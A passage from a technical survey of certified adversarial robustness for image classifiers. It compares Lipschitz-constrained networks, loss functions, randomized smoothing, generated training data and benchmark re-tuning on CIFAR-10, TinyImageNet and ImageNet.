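CPL is a residual layer, which adds a correction to its input, and it scales the correction so that the whole layer is 1-Lipschitz. SLL combines this form with AOL's rescaling. Sandwich places an activation between two matrices taken from one larger orthogonal matrix.

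### LiResNet and BRONet

An ordinary residual block computes x + g(x), and the simplest bound on its Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of g. If g has a constant of 0.5 in each of 12 blocks, the bound for the whole stack is 1.5¹², or about 130. LiResNet makes g a convolution with no activation, so the block is a single linear map, I + W, whose constant can be estimated directly. For example, if W halves every vector and reverses it, the simple bound is 1.5 but the true constant is 0.5. This made deeper networks practical, though Hu and colleagues report in the 2024 paper that gains shrank after about a dozen blocks and that the networks still couldn't fit the CIFAR-10 training set.

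BRONet replaces LiResNet's penalised convolutions with orthogonal ones that need no iteration. Its layer is a block reflector,

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has fewer columns than rows. The formula reverses every vector that the columns of V can combine to make and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged, so all lengths stay the same. The only matrix to invert is as small as the number of columns in V. A single layer of this kind cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, since it can only reflect, but a stack of them can represent many more.

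The choice of orthogonal layer seems to affect accuracy less than it affects how large the network can be. Lai and colleagues compared SOC, LOT and BRO in the same small architecture on TinyImageNet. At the narrowest width, clean accuracy was 40.2% with LOT, 39.4% with BRO and 38.0% with SOC. At twice that width, BRO reached 40.7%, while LOT ran out of memory.

### LipNeXt: updating orthogonal matrices directly

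Cayley, SOC and BRO layers all learn unrestricted weights and convert them into orthogonal matrices during training. LipNeXt stores an orthogonal matrix X and updates it without leaving the set of orthogonal matrices:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss and remove the part that would make X non-orthogonal.
2. Scale the rest by the learning rate and turn it into a small skew-symmetric matrix A.
3. Replace X with X·exp(A), which is again orthogonal.

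In two dimensions, X might be a rotation, and each update turns it slightly further. Because the update is small, a few terms of the series for exp(A) are enough. SOC needs more terms because it has to exponentiate the whole weight matrix. For a turn of 0.03 radians, LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2, which stretches every vector by about one part in ten million. After 10,000 such updates, the error would reach 0.1%, so LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

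LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, reverses its sign. A kernel that averages neighbouring pixels doesn't preserve distances because it erases a checkerboard pattern.

LipNeXt uses the shifts directly. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a small share of them by one position in each of the four directions, and undoes the mixing. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of some of the channels. Enough blocks together combine information from distant parts of the picture, as a stack of small convolutions would. The shifts wrap values around from one edge of the picture to the opposite edge, so the network also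 adds a learned signal that marks each position.

On CIFAR-10, the smaller LipNeXt has about as many weights as BRONet-L and is within 0.1 points of it in clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy is 0.6, 2.0 and 3.4 points higher at the three radii. The larger LipNeXt reaches 85.0% clean accuracy, but with four times as many weights. On TinyImageNet, even the smaller LipNeXt improves on BRONet, by 1.3 points in clean accuracy and 3.0 points in certified accuracy at 36/255.

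### How the loss trades clean accuracy for larger radii

An ordinary network can be made 1-Lipschitz without losing clean accuracy. Dividing its scores by its Lipschitz constant changes none of its predictions, but it leaves the margins tiny. Brau and colleagues measured a margin of 10.2 for an undefended ResNet-56 on one CIFAR-10 image, yet a perturbation of length 0.07 reduced it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network certified the same image to a radius of 0.24. Clean accuracy falls when training has to produce margins large enough to certify such a radius on thousands of images at once.

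The loss function determines which images get the larger margins. A common form subtracts an offset m from the score of the true class, divides all scores by a temperature t, computes the cross-entropy and multiplies it by t. With two classes and a margin of M, this gives

loss = t · ln(1 + e^((m − M)/t)).

A typical offset is √2·ε, the margin needed to certify an image at radius ε in a 1-Lipschitz network. The slope of the loss measures how strongly training pushes an image's margin upwards, from 0 (no push) to 1 (the maximum). The table gives this slope for three images, with margins of −0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The network misclassifies the first and can certify the second at a radius of 36/255 and the third at 108/255.

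| Offset and temperature | M = −0.1 | M = 0.3 | M = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.2, t = 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| m = 0.6, t = 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| m = 0.2, t = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

With the small offset and low temperature, training focuses almost entirely on correcting the misclassified image. Raising the offset gives equal weight to an image that is already correct. Raising the temperature spreads the weight over all three images, including one that needs no further training to be certified at any of the standard radii. A network that cannot fit everything will then certify more images at large radii and misclassify more unperturbed ones. Brau and colleagues describe the same effect of higher temperatures in practice.

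AOL's results follow this pattern. Its developers, Prach and Lampert, also added the temperature to the loss. Their network certifies 49.0% of images at 108/255, compared with 45.9% for the smaller LipNeXt, but its clean accuracy is 9.9 points lower than the smaller LipNeXt's and 13.4 points lower than the larger one's. The LipNeXt paper calls AOL's figure the only exception to LipNeXt's lead, but SLL's 47.1% is also higher than either LipNeXt network's result.

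AOL's lead at 108/255 probably doesn't come from its layers. In the 2024 paper, Hu and colleagues tried seven kinds of dense layer in one CIFAR-10 network, with the same loss and training data, and AOL layers gave the lowest certified accuracy at that radius. A LipNeXt trained with a loss that favours large margins might therefore pass 49.0%, presumably with somewhat lower clean accuracy.

Later losses are designed to reduce training on images that don't need it. LiResNet and LipNeXt use EMMA, which sets the offset separately for each rival class, so training requires a large margin mainly over close rivals. BRONet's logit-annealing loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the true class after the offset and temperature are applied, and β is a positive hyperparameter. This factor shrinks the loss further as p approaches 1, so training can focus on other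 images.

Lai and colleagues designed it as an alternative to certificate regularisation, which rewards larger margins without limit. They argue that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every image a large margin. The underfitting of LiResNets on CIFAR-10 supports this better than their theorem does. The theorem sets a minimum for a loss that lies between 0 and 1, but their bound on a network's capacity grows with the average length of an image. For CIFAR-10 images that length is around 28 if pixel values average 0.5, so for any realistic margin the theorem's minimum is below zero, which the loss exceeds anyway.

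On CIFAR-10, the new loss raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255. On BRONet-L, clean accuracy rose from 81.0% to 81.6% and certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 70.2% to 70.6%, while certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 43.0% to 42.5%. On the medium-sized BRONet, clean accuracy rose by 0.7 points and certified accuracy at 108/255 fell by 2.0 points. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the loss raised both clean and certified accuracy.

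On CIFAR-10, the larger of LipNeXt's two networks similarly beats the smaller by 3.5 points in clean accuracy and 2.0 points in certified accuracy at 36/255, but trails it by 2.6 points at 108/255. On TinyImageNet, the larger network is better at every radius.

### Robust images that the margin cannot certify

A Lipschitz certificate is computed as if the margin falls at the fastest permitted rate in every direction, so the certified radius is too small where the network changes more slowly. In the 2024 paper, Hu and colleagues list accuracies under AutoAttack for SLL X-Large on CIFAR-10, and the table below compares them with the certified accuracies above.

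| SLL X-Large, share of images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but an attack succeeds | 3.0 | 7.9 | 13.1 |
| Withstands the attack, but no proof | 5.5 | 9.7 | 13.1 |
| Certified | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |

At 108/255, the network withstands the attack on 60.2% of images, so tighter certificates could in principle raise certified accuracy by up to 13.1 points without lowering clean accuracy. For the ℓ∞ networks at 8/255, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is less than 1.4 points. At 36/255, CPL XL withstands the attack on 71.3% of images and is certified on 64.4%, a gap of 6.9 points.

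The SLL figures are uncertain. The 2024 paper lists SLL X-Large with 51.3% certified accuracy at 108/255, which would beat AOL, but the 2025 and 2026 papers list 47.1%. The 2024 paper also reports that an error in the public SLL code made the layers exceed their Lipschitz limit. Correcting that error would explain the lower figure, although none of the three papers says so.

The GloRo and LiResNet certificates depend on similar details, because both methods estimate each layer's Lipschitz constant by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weights until it aligns with the direction they stretch most. The estimate approaches the true constant from below, so stopping early makes the certified radii too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of GloRo's reference code that exposed exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test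 images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than that figure allows.

LipNeXt's training uses low-precision arithmetic, which Brau and colleagues also list as a possible source of error. Small errors can compound across the network's 32 blocks, which apply 96 orthogonal matrices. If each matrix stretched vectors by 0.1%, the true Lipschitz constant could be as high as 1.10 and the reported radii about 10% too large. Resetting the matrices after each pass through the data should keep the error well below that.

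### How much of the gap has closed?

The starting points are the 2021 networks Cayley Large on CIFAR-10 and GloRo on TinyImageNet, and the latest result comes from the larger LipNeXt. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained baseline is the WideResNet-70-16 trained for ℓ2 0.5 without extra data. On TinyImageNet, it is De Palma's PreActResNet18, trained for ℓ∞ 1/255. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Dataset and baseline | Baseline's clean accuracy | Gap in 2021 | Gap for LipNeXt | Share closed |
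|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 20.18 | 9.78 | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 | 90.90 | 16.30 | 5.90 | 64% |
| TinyImageNet, undefended CNN7 | 47.96 | 12.46 | 2.46 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet, adversarially trained PreActResNet18 | 50.90 | 15.40 | 5.40 | 65% |
| TinyImageNet, undefended ResNeXt-101, pretrained | 82 | 46.5 | 36.5 | 22% |

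Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 11.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.6 on TinyImageNet over the same period, so none of the gain in clean accuracy came from weaker guarantees. However, Local-Lip, also from 2021, had higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than Cayley Large, at 77.4%. Measured from that figure, certified networks have closed 44% of the gap to the undefended WideResNet.

The ResNeXt-101 in the last row is a classifier that Hu and colleagues used in 2024 to filter generated images. It had been trained on 940 million photographs before they retrained its final layer on TinyImageNet, so the comparison is unequal, but it shows how far a baseline of 48% or 51% is below what undefended networks can achieve on this dataset.

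The adversarially trained WideResNet also has much higher measured robustness. It withstands attacks on 74.50% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt is certified robust on 73.2% at a radius of 36/255, less than a third as large.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by majority vote over noisy copies of it. It also certifies ℓ2 radii, but with a small chance of error. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and p is a lower confidence limit on the winning class's share of the vote, the certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

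An ordinary network is unreliable on noisy images. Training it on such images helps, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* notes that this can lower clean accuracy. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, from Hu and colleagues' 2024 paper. Clean accuracy varies along a row because different radii call for different amounts of noise.

| CIFAR-10 method | Year | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
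|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 2019 | 75.0 / 61.0 | 75.0 / 43.0 | 66.0 / 22.0 |
| SmoothAdv, adversarially trained | 2019 | 84.3 / 74.9 | 80.1 / 63.4 | 62.2 / 39.6 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 2022 | 91.2 / 79.3 | 91.2 / 65.5 | 81.5 / 35.5 |

Carlini and colleagues use a pretrained diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. Their clean accuracy is 91.2%, which is 6.2 points above LipNeXt's. They also certify 79.3% of images at a radius of 0.25 (64/255), while LipNeXt certifies 73.2% at the smaller radius of 36/255. But LipNeXt uses no pretrained model, its certificate is deterministic, and it needs one pass per image instead of tens of thousands.

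### A 2026 claim based on an estimated constant

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports still better results on CIFAR-10. Its method, GenEllips, has 90.14% clean accuracy and a stated certified accuracy of 84.5% at radius 0.25 and 78.2% at radius 0.5.

GenEllips passes each image through a pretrained encoder, a network that turns the image into a list of features. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features and chooses the class whose distribution best fits the image's features. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove how far the features can move before that choice changes. To convert that distance into a radius around the image, they need an upper bound on how fast the encoder's features can change near that image.

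GenEllips only estimates that rate, using a method called CLEVER that samples points around the image. Sampling can miss the direction in which the features change fastest. If the true rate were twice the estimate, the safe radius would be about half the one reported. The 84.5% is therefore an estimate of certified accuracy, and GenEllips does not belong in the record until someone proves a bound on the rate.

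## How much accuracy do larger networks and more training data recover?

On CIFAR-10, adding generated training images raised the clean accuracy of recent ℓ2-certified networks by 3 to 6 points and their certified accuracy by more. At ℓ∞ 8/255, generated images added almost 5 points of clean accuracy to one design and none to another. Enlarging a network without adding data has usually helped less. Doubling the size of LipNeXt gave the largest gain from size, 4.5 points of clean accuracy, but that gain is the least certain.

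### Wider networks under interval bounds

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how far interval bounds exaggerate a network's possible outputs. Their measure, tightness, is the radius of the smallest box that contains the real outputs, divided by the radius of the box that intervals produce. For a network of L linear layers with weights W₁ to W_L, those radii are

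exact: |W_L ⋯ W₁| · ε

interval: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| · ε,

where the bars replace every entry with its absolute value. The exact formula multiplies the matrices first, so entries of opposite sign can cancel. The interval formula removes the signs too early for that.

Without its ReLUs, the two-neuron network from the MNIST section has a margin of 2x₂ − 0.3, which varies by up to 0.2 in either direction at radius 0.1. The interval bound on that variation is 0.2(1 + w). Tightness, the ratio of the actual variation to the bound, is therefore 0.5 at w = 1 and 0.71 at w = 0.4. Lowering w from 1 to 0.4 made the network misclassify image B, but it also made the bounds tighter.

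Before training, the tightness of interval bounds falls polynomially as linear networks get wider and exponentially as they get deeper. Interval training then raises tightness almost to 1, the value for exact bounds, but this restricts the network's weights. In a two-layer linear network with d inputs and d outputs, exact bounds generally leave only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined matrix free, or 19 of 100 when d = 10. Mao and colleagues also prove that squeezing many features into a few makes interval bounds inherently imprecise, so a trained network needs enough width to have tight bounds.

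The paper tested CNN7 at widths from half to 16 times the standard. Extra width improved on the best certified accuracies of the time, while extra depth did not. These gains were in certified accuracy, and according to the paper, networks gain tightness at the expense of clean accuracy. The result supports using wider networks, but it is weak evidence that width would recover much of the 36 points of clean accuracy lost at 8/255.

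### Generated images at ℓ∞ 8/255

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images like those in its training set, so it can supply millions of new ones. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) showed that generated images improve adversarial training. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) then applied the approach to classifiers with deterministic certificates, using two network designs for each norm. A later version, *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024), was published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

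The diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, so the experiment used no outside photographs. Each training pass still covered 50,000 images, with 30% real and 70% drawn from a pool of 1, 5 or 10 million generated ones. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, for each network's longest training run. The exception is the SortNet with dropout, which did better with the shorter run shown.

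| Generated images | ℓ∞-distance net, ℓ∞ 8/255, 1,600 passes | SortNet with dropout, ℓ∞ 8/255, 3,000 passes | SortNet without dropout, ℓ∞ 8/255, 6,000 passes | LOT, large, ℓ2 36/255, 600 passes | GloRo, large, ℓ2 36/255, 2,400 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.19 / 34.00 | 53.38 / 39.72 | 54.81 / 36.50 | 76.62 / 64.39 | 79.33 / 65.21 |
| 1 million | 62.02 / 37.53 | 52.50 / 41.23 | 54.72 / 41.76 | 81.24 / 68.93 | 80.20 / 68.05 |
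| 5 million | 61.39 / 37.20 | 52.78 / 40.35 | 54.36 / 41.52 | 81.42 / 69.05 | 80.28 / 68.12 |
| 10 million | 61.40 / 37.03 | 53.29 / 41.32 | 54.75 / 41.78 | 81.20 / 69.03 | 80.00 / 68.11 |

Training with a million generated images raised the distance net's clean accuracy by 4.83 points, to 62.02%, and its certified accuracy by 3.53 points. At this radius, its clean accuracy is almost 7 points higher than CC-Dist's, and its certified accuracy is 2.5 points higher. With more images, a design from early 2021 therefore beats the best ReLU networks on both measures, though those ReLU networks were not trained on the same images in this study.

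The generated images affected SortNet differently, raising its certified accuracy to 41.78%, 1.39 points above its published record, while its clean accuracy stayed near 55%. Dropout, which randomly deletes values during training, seems to explain part of this. Removing dropout lowered certified accuracy by more than 2 points at both training lengths without generated images, but helped slightly when they were included. Altstidl and colleagues conclude that the generated images act as a regulariser. Because SortNet also uses random deletion as its shortcut for sorting, the version without dropout is probably close to a distance net.

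The study did not include the ℓ∞ perturbation radius of 2/255. It also did not vary the size of the ℓ∞ networks, because the computation they require grows with the square of their width.

### Where do the gains level off?

Almost all of the benefit came from the first million generated images. Going from 1 million to 10 million raised or lowered certified accuracy by at most half a point for every network in the table. The benefit must level off at or below 1 million images, which is 20 times the size of the real training set, but the study includes no smaller pool to show where.

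The training schedule helps explain why larger pools of generated images add so little. Each pass includes 35,000 generated images, so the large LOT network processed about 21 million over 600 passes, counting repeats. That is about 21 repetitions per image with the smallest pool and two with the largest. The same network trained without generated images processed every real photograph 600 times. Twenty-one repetitions are apparently too few for memorising individual images to do much harm.

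More data also made longer training worthwhile. Extending training from 200 to 600 passes raised the large LOT network's clean accuracy from 80.29% to 81.42% with 5 million generated images, but lowered it from 77.21% to 76.62% without them. After 600 passes, the large LOT network was 0.86 points more accurate on clean images than the small one with the generated images, but no more accurate without them (76.62% against 76.75%). GloRo fits this pattern less well, since its largest network beat its smallest by nearly 2 points with or without the extra images.

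According to Altstidl and colleagues, the gap between a network's training and test accuracy before any images are added is a good predictor of how much robustness it gains from the added images. Networks with a larger gap tend to gain more.

### Generated images in stronger ℓ2 networks

In their 2024 paper, Hu and colleagues tested the mixture itself, using LiResNet extended with large orthogonal dense layers. All figures below are certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

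| Real to generated images in each batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| 1 : 1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| 1 : 2 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| 1 : 3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| Generated only | 75.4 | 47.6 |

The network trained only on generated images had certified accuracy 6.2 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10's real test images than the one trained only on real photographs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to generated images being easier to classify on average. They argue that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to fit hard images, so training on easier ones lets it use that capacity to widen its margins. But the two networks also trained on different numbers of distinct images, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of difficulty.

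Outside data entered this experiment indirectly, through the pretrained ResNeXt-101 from the previous section. Hu and colleagues used it to score the generated images and discarded the worst-scoring fifth. On CIFAR-10, at a ratio of 1:1, the unfiltered images already gave 76.1% and filtering added only 0.4 points, so it explains little of the gain. On CIFAR-100, where generated images more often had the wrong label, filtering added 1.2 points.

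Capacity had a smaller effect than data. Adding eight dense layers to LiResNet raised certified accuracy from 70.0% to 73.4%, and adding sixteen raised it only to 73.7%.

The table below compares CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without generated images. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at radii 36/255 and 108/255.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Without generated images | With generated images |
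|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 2024 version | 83 | 81.0 / 69.8 / 42.9 | 87.0 / 78.1 / 53.5 |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6 / 70.6 / 42.5 | 87.2 / 78.3 / 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | 85.0 / 73.2 / 43.3 | 88.2 / 79.2 / 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 | – | 92.7 / 81.7 / 55.8 |

Adding generated images to the training data raises certified accuracy more at larger radii. Lai and colleagues' BRONet gained 5.6 points of clean accuracy, 7.7 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 and 12.0 points at 108/255. The generated images also narrowed the differences between designs. LipNeXt, which has 256 million weights, almost four times as many as BRONet, led it by 3.4 points of clean accuracy without the generated images but by only 1.0 point with them.

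### Why did a larger LipNeXt certify fewer images?

When LipNeXt was trained without generated images, quadrupling its number of weights to 256 million raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered certified accuracy at radii of 72/255 and 108/255. Hu and colleagues say the trend continued in even larger networks and attribute it to robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness keeps improving on the training images but gets worse on new ones.

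Clean accuracy can hold up when margins shrink on new images, because a correct classification needs a much smaller margin than a certified one. Suppose a network gives its training images a margin of 0.65 but loses 0.15 of that on similar new images. It still classifies a new image with the remaining margin of 0.50 correctly, and can certify it at 72/255, which needs 0.40, but not at 108/255, which needs 0.60. A larger network can memorise more about each training image, so the loss of margin on new images may grow even as the network classifies more of them correctly.

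The effect of generated images supports this explanation, since they helped the 256-million-weight network most at the radius where enlarging it had reduced accuracy most. Accuracies on the training set would test the explanation directly, but the paper doesn't report them. The CIFAR-100 results fit it less well, because the larger network was better at every radius without extra images, even though each class has only a tenth as many photographs as in CIFAR-10. Perhaps the task is so hard that even 256 million weights don't fit the training images.

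This account also differs from that of the 2024 paper, which attributed the same shortage of robustness to underfitting. Each explanation may be right for a different network. An 83-million-weight LiResNet that can't fit the training set benefits from easier images, while a LipNeXt three times as large may need more images to keep it from memorising the training set.

### Width and depth on 400 ImageNet classes

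Hu and colleagues studied how LipNeXt scales on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with an ℓ2 radius of 1. These accuracies are not comparable with results on all 1,000 classes or on ImageNet64. Each pair lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Width, at depth 32 | Result | Depth, at width 2,048 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5 / 22.9 | 8 | 30.7 / 22.4 |
| 1,456 | 43.5 / 24.5 | 16 | 43.5 / 24.7 |
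| 2,048 | 45.8 / 26.2 | 32 | 45.8 / 26.2 |
| 2,896 | 48.5 / 28.2 | 64 | 47.0 / 26.9 |
| 4,096 | 51.7 / 30.0 | 128 | 47.5 / 26.8 |

Each step in either column doubles the number of weights. Each doubling through greater width raised clean accuracy by 2.3 to 3.2 points and certified accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 raised clean accuracy by only half a point.

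The plateau in accuracy with depth is doubtful, though. Hu and colleagues also compared networks of different shapes, each with a billion weights. For the network with depth 128 and width 2,048, they report 50.1% clean and 28.9% certified accuracy in this comparison, 2.6 and 2.1 points higher than in the table above. The paper doesn't explain the difference. With the higher figures, the last doubling of depth would have added as much accuracy as a doubling of width. The 30.7% clean accuracy at depth 8 also looks odd, because at the next depth clean accuracy rises by 12.8 points and certified accuracy by only 2.3.

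Among the billion-weight networks, the one with depth 32 did best, with 51.7% clean and 30.0% certified accuracy. Clean accuracy varied by only 2.2 points across all five shapes, less than the unexplained difference between the two results for a single shape.

### ImageNet at full resolution

ℓ2 networks have also reached ImageNet at its ordinary resolution, with all 1,000 classes. The LipNeXt networks for the two radii are separate, each with its own training radius. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

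| Network | Weights | Generated images | ℓ2 36/255 | ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| LiResNet, 2024 version | 83 million | 2 million | 49.0 / 38.3 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

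Adding generated images to the training data raised BRONet's clean and certified accuracy by about 3 points each. The billion-weight LipNeXt, trained without generated images, has 3.6 points higher clean accuracy than BRONet trained with them, and 0.4 points lower certified accuracy. Doubling LipNeXt to 2 billion weights added 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points of certified accuracy at 36/255. Although the billion-weight LipNeXt is larger than BRONet, it completes one pass through the data in 8.9 minutes on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

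An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is a weaker threat on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. If the images have the usual 224×224 pixels, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can shift each of the 150,528 values by less than a tenth of an 8-bit step, compared with 0.65 of a step on CIFAR-10. Radius 1 allows about 0.66 of a step, so by this measure it is closer to 36/255 on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt reaches 41.0% clean accuracy at radius 1. Large undefended networks had passed 83% on full-size ImageNet by 2018, so the gap is more than 42 points at radius 1 and more than 26 at 36/255.

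### Does doubling LipNeXt really add 4.5 points?

When LipNeXt is trained with generated images, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 88.2% at 256 million weights to 92.7% at 512 million. That difference of 450 test images is too large for sampling error to explain. But the gain differs greatly from the paper's other results, especially in the share of errors that each increase in network size removes.

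| Enlargement of LipNeXt | Gain in clean accuracy | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with generated images, 256 to 512 million | 4.5 | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 with generated images, 256 to 512 million | 1.5 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 without generated images, 64 to 256 million | 3.5 | 19% |
| 400 ImageNet classes, each doubling by width | 2.3 to 3.2 | 4% to 6% |
| ImageNet at 36/255, 1 to 2 billion | 1.1 | 2% |

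The doubling also raised clean accuracy more than certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the reverse was true on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 4.5 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2.5. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 1.5 points and certified accuracy at the same radius by 4.0.

The jump may be a real effect of size, since 512 million weights might be enough to fit images that smaller networks could not. Different loss settings could also explain it, since earlier results for Lipschitz networks show that these settings can favour clean accuracy. It could also be a misprint, given the two conflicting results for one network in the 400-class experiments. The paper does not discuss the jump. It also does not report a 512-million-weight network trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images, which would show how much of the gain depends on them.

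ICLR, a leading conference, accepted the paper by Hu and colleagues for 2026. The paper links to code, but a limited search in October 2026 found no working repository, trained checkpoints, published reviewer discussion or independent replication, though any of these may exist. A checkpoint would settle most of the question with little computation, because anyone could use it to measure clean accuracy and certified radii with one pass per test image and to check that the stored matrices are orthogonal.

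For now, 88.2% clean and 79.2% certified accuracy is the better-supported result, because BRONet and LiResNet, trained by two separate groups, come within about a point of both figures. The larger LipNeXt's 81.7% certified accuracy is less surprising than its clean accuracy, but both figures come from the same unreplicated network.

### Do the baselines gain as much?

Generated images have also helped adversarially trained networks. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports 70.69% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, 4.58 points above the previous best. SortNet's certified record rose by 1.39 points at the same radius with images from the same kind of diffusion model.

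A fair comparison gives extra data to both the certified network and its baseline, or to neither. The baselines below are the RobustBench networks from the section on ordinary networks. At ℓ∞ 8/255, the baselines are the highest-ranked entry without extra or synthetic images (86.10% clean accuracy) and the leader with 300 million synthetic images (93.68%). For ℓ2, they are the two WideResNet-70-16 entries (90.90% and 94.74%). Gaps are in percentage points of clean accuracy.

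| Certified network on CIFAR-10 | Gap when neither has extra data | Gap when both do |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance net, 8/255 | 28.91 | 31.66 |
| BRONet, ℓ2 | 9.30 | 7.54 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million, ℓ2 | 5.90 | 6.54 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million, ℓ2 | – | 2.04 |

By this standard, extra data narrowed the gap for BRONet and widened it slightly for the smaller of these two LipNeXt models. At ℓ∞ 8/255, extra data widened the gap by almost 3 points, although the leader is also a much larger network than the distance net and used far more synthetic images. LipNeXt shows a clear narrowing only if the 92.7% result is included.

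Generated training images may narrow the gap to an undefended network, because they help ordinary training less reliably than certified training. The 2024 paper by Hu and colleagues cites a study in which too many generated images lowered an undefended classifier's accuracy. Adding generated images reduces the 256-million-weight LipNeXt's gap from 9.78 points to 6.58, measured against an undefended WideResNet-28-10 trained without extra data.

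On TinyImageNet, the gap disappears in such a one-sided comparison. Generated images raised the 2024 LiResNet's clean accuracy from 40.9% to 48.4% and its certified accuracy at ℓ2 36/255 from 26.2% to 37.0%. With them, it is slightly more accurate on clean images than the undefended CNN7 (47.96%), but still more than 33 points less accurate than the pretrained classifier that filtered its training images.

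## How much of the reported progress comes from tuning and evaluation?

Older certified-training methods can achieve part of the apparent clean-accuracy gain of newer ones when their settings are better tuned. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, SABR's developers reported 79.24% clean and 62.84% certified accuracy in 2023. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos searched its training settings more widely in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) and reached 81.96% and 64.11%. These results roughly match those of CC-Dist, the 2026 distillation method, and SABR doesn't need a teacher network. At radius 8/255, retuning plain interval training closes more than half of the clean-accuracy gap between the 2021 interval-trained network and CC-Dist.

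### One codebase for every method

Papers on certified training usually copy other methods' results from earlier publications, because retraining and verifying every network would take too long. Mao and colleagues object that the copied results were obtained with different verifiers, time limits and training schedules, and that researchers systematically under-tune their settings. They retrained six certified training methods on CNN7 in one codebase for their benchmark, CTBench, and checked every network with the same complete verifier, allowing 1,000 seconds per image.

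CTBench also corrected two faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. Some programs split a large batch of images into parts to save memory and computed each neuron's mean and spread separately for each part. Others used one set of values for the loss on attacked images and another for the loss on unperturbed images, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks. CTBench computes the values once, from the full batch, and uses them for both losses. Any of the methods can then include some ordinary loss, which at small radii could improve both clean and certified accuracy.

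For each method, Mao and colleagues then tried several values of settings such as the training radius and the penalty on large weights. They aimed for the highest certified accuracy and treated any rise in clean accuracy as a bonus. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

| Method | Published earlier | CTBench, main result | CTBench, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
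| IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 66.85 / 55.32 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 67.56 / 56.69 |
| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 77.82 / 63.62 |
| TAPS | 75.09 / 61.56 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 74.76 / 61.37 |
| STAPS | 79.76 / 62.98 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 76.88 / 63.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 78.91 / 64.00 |

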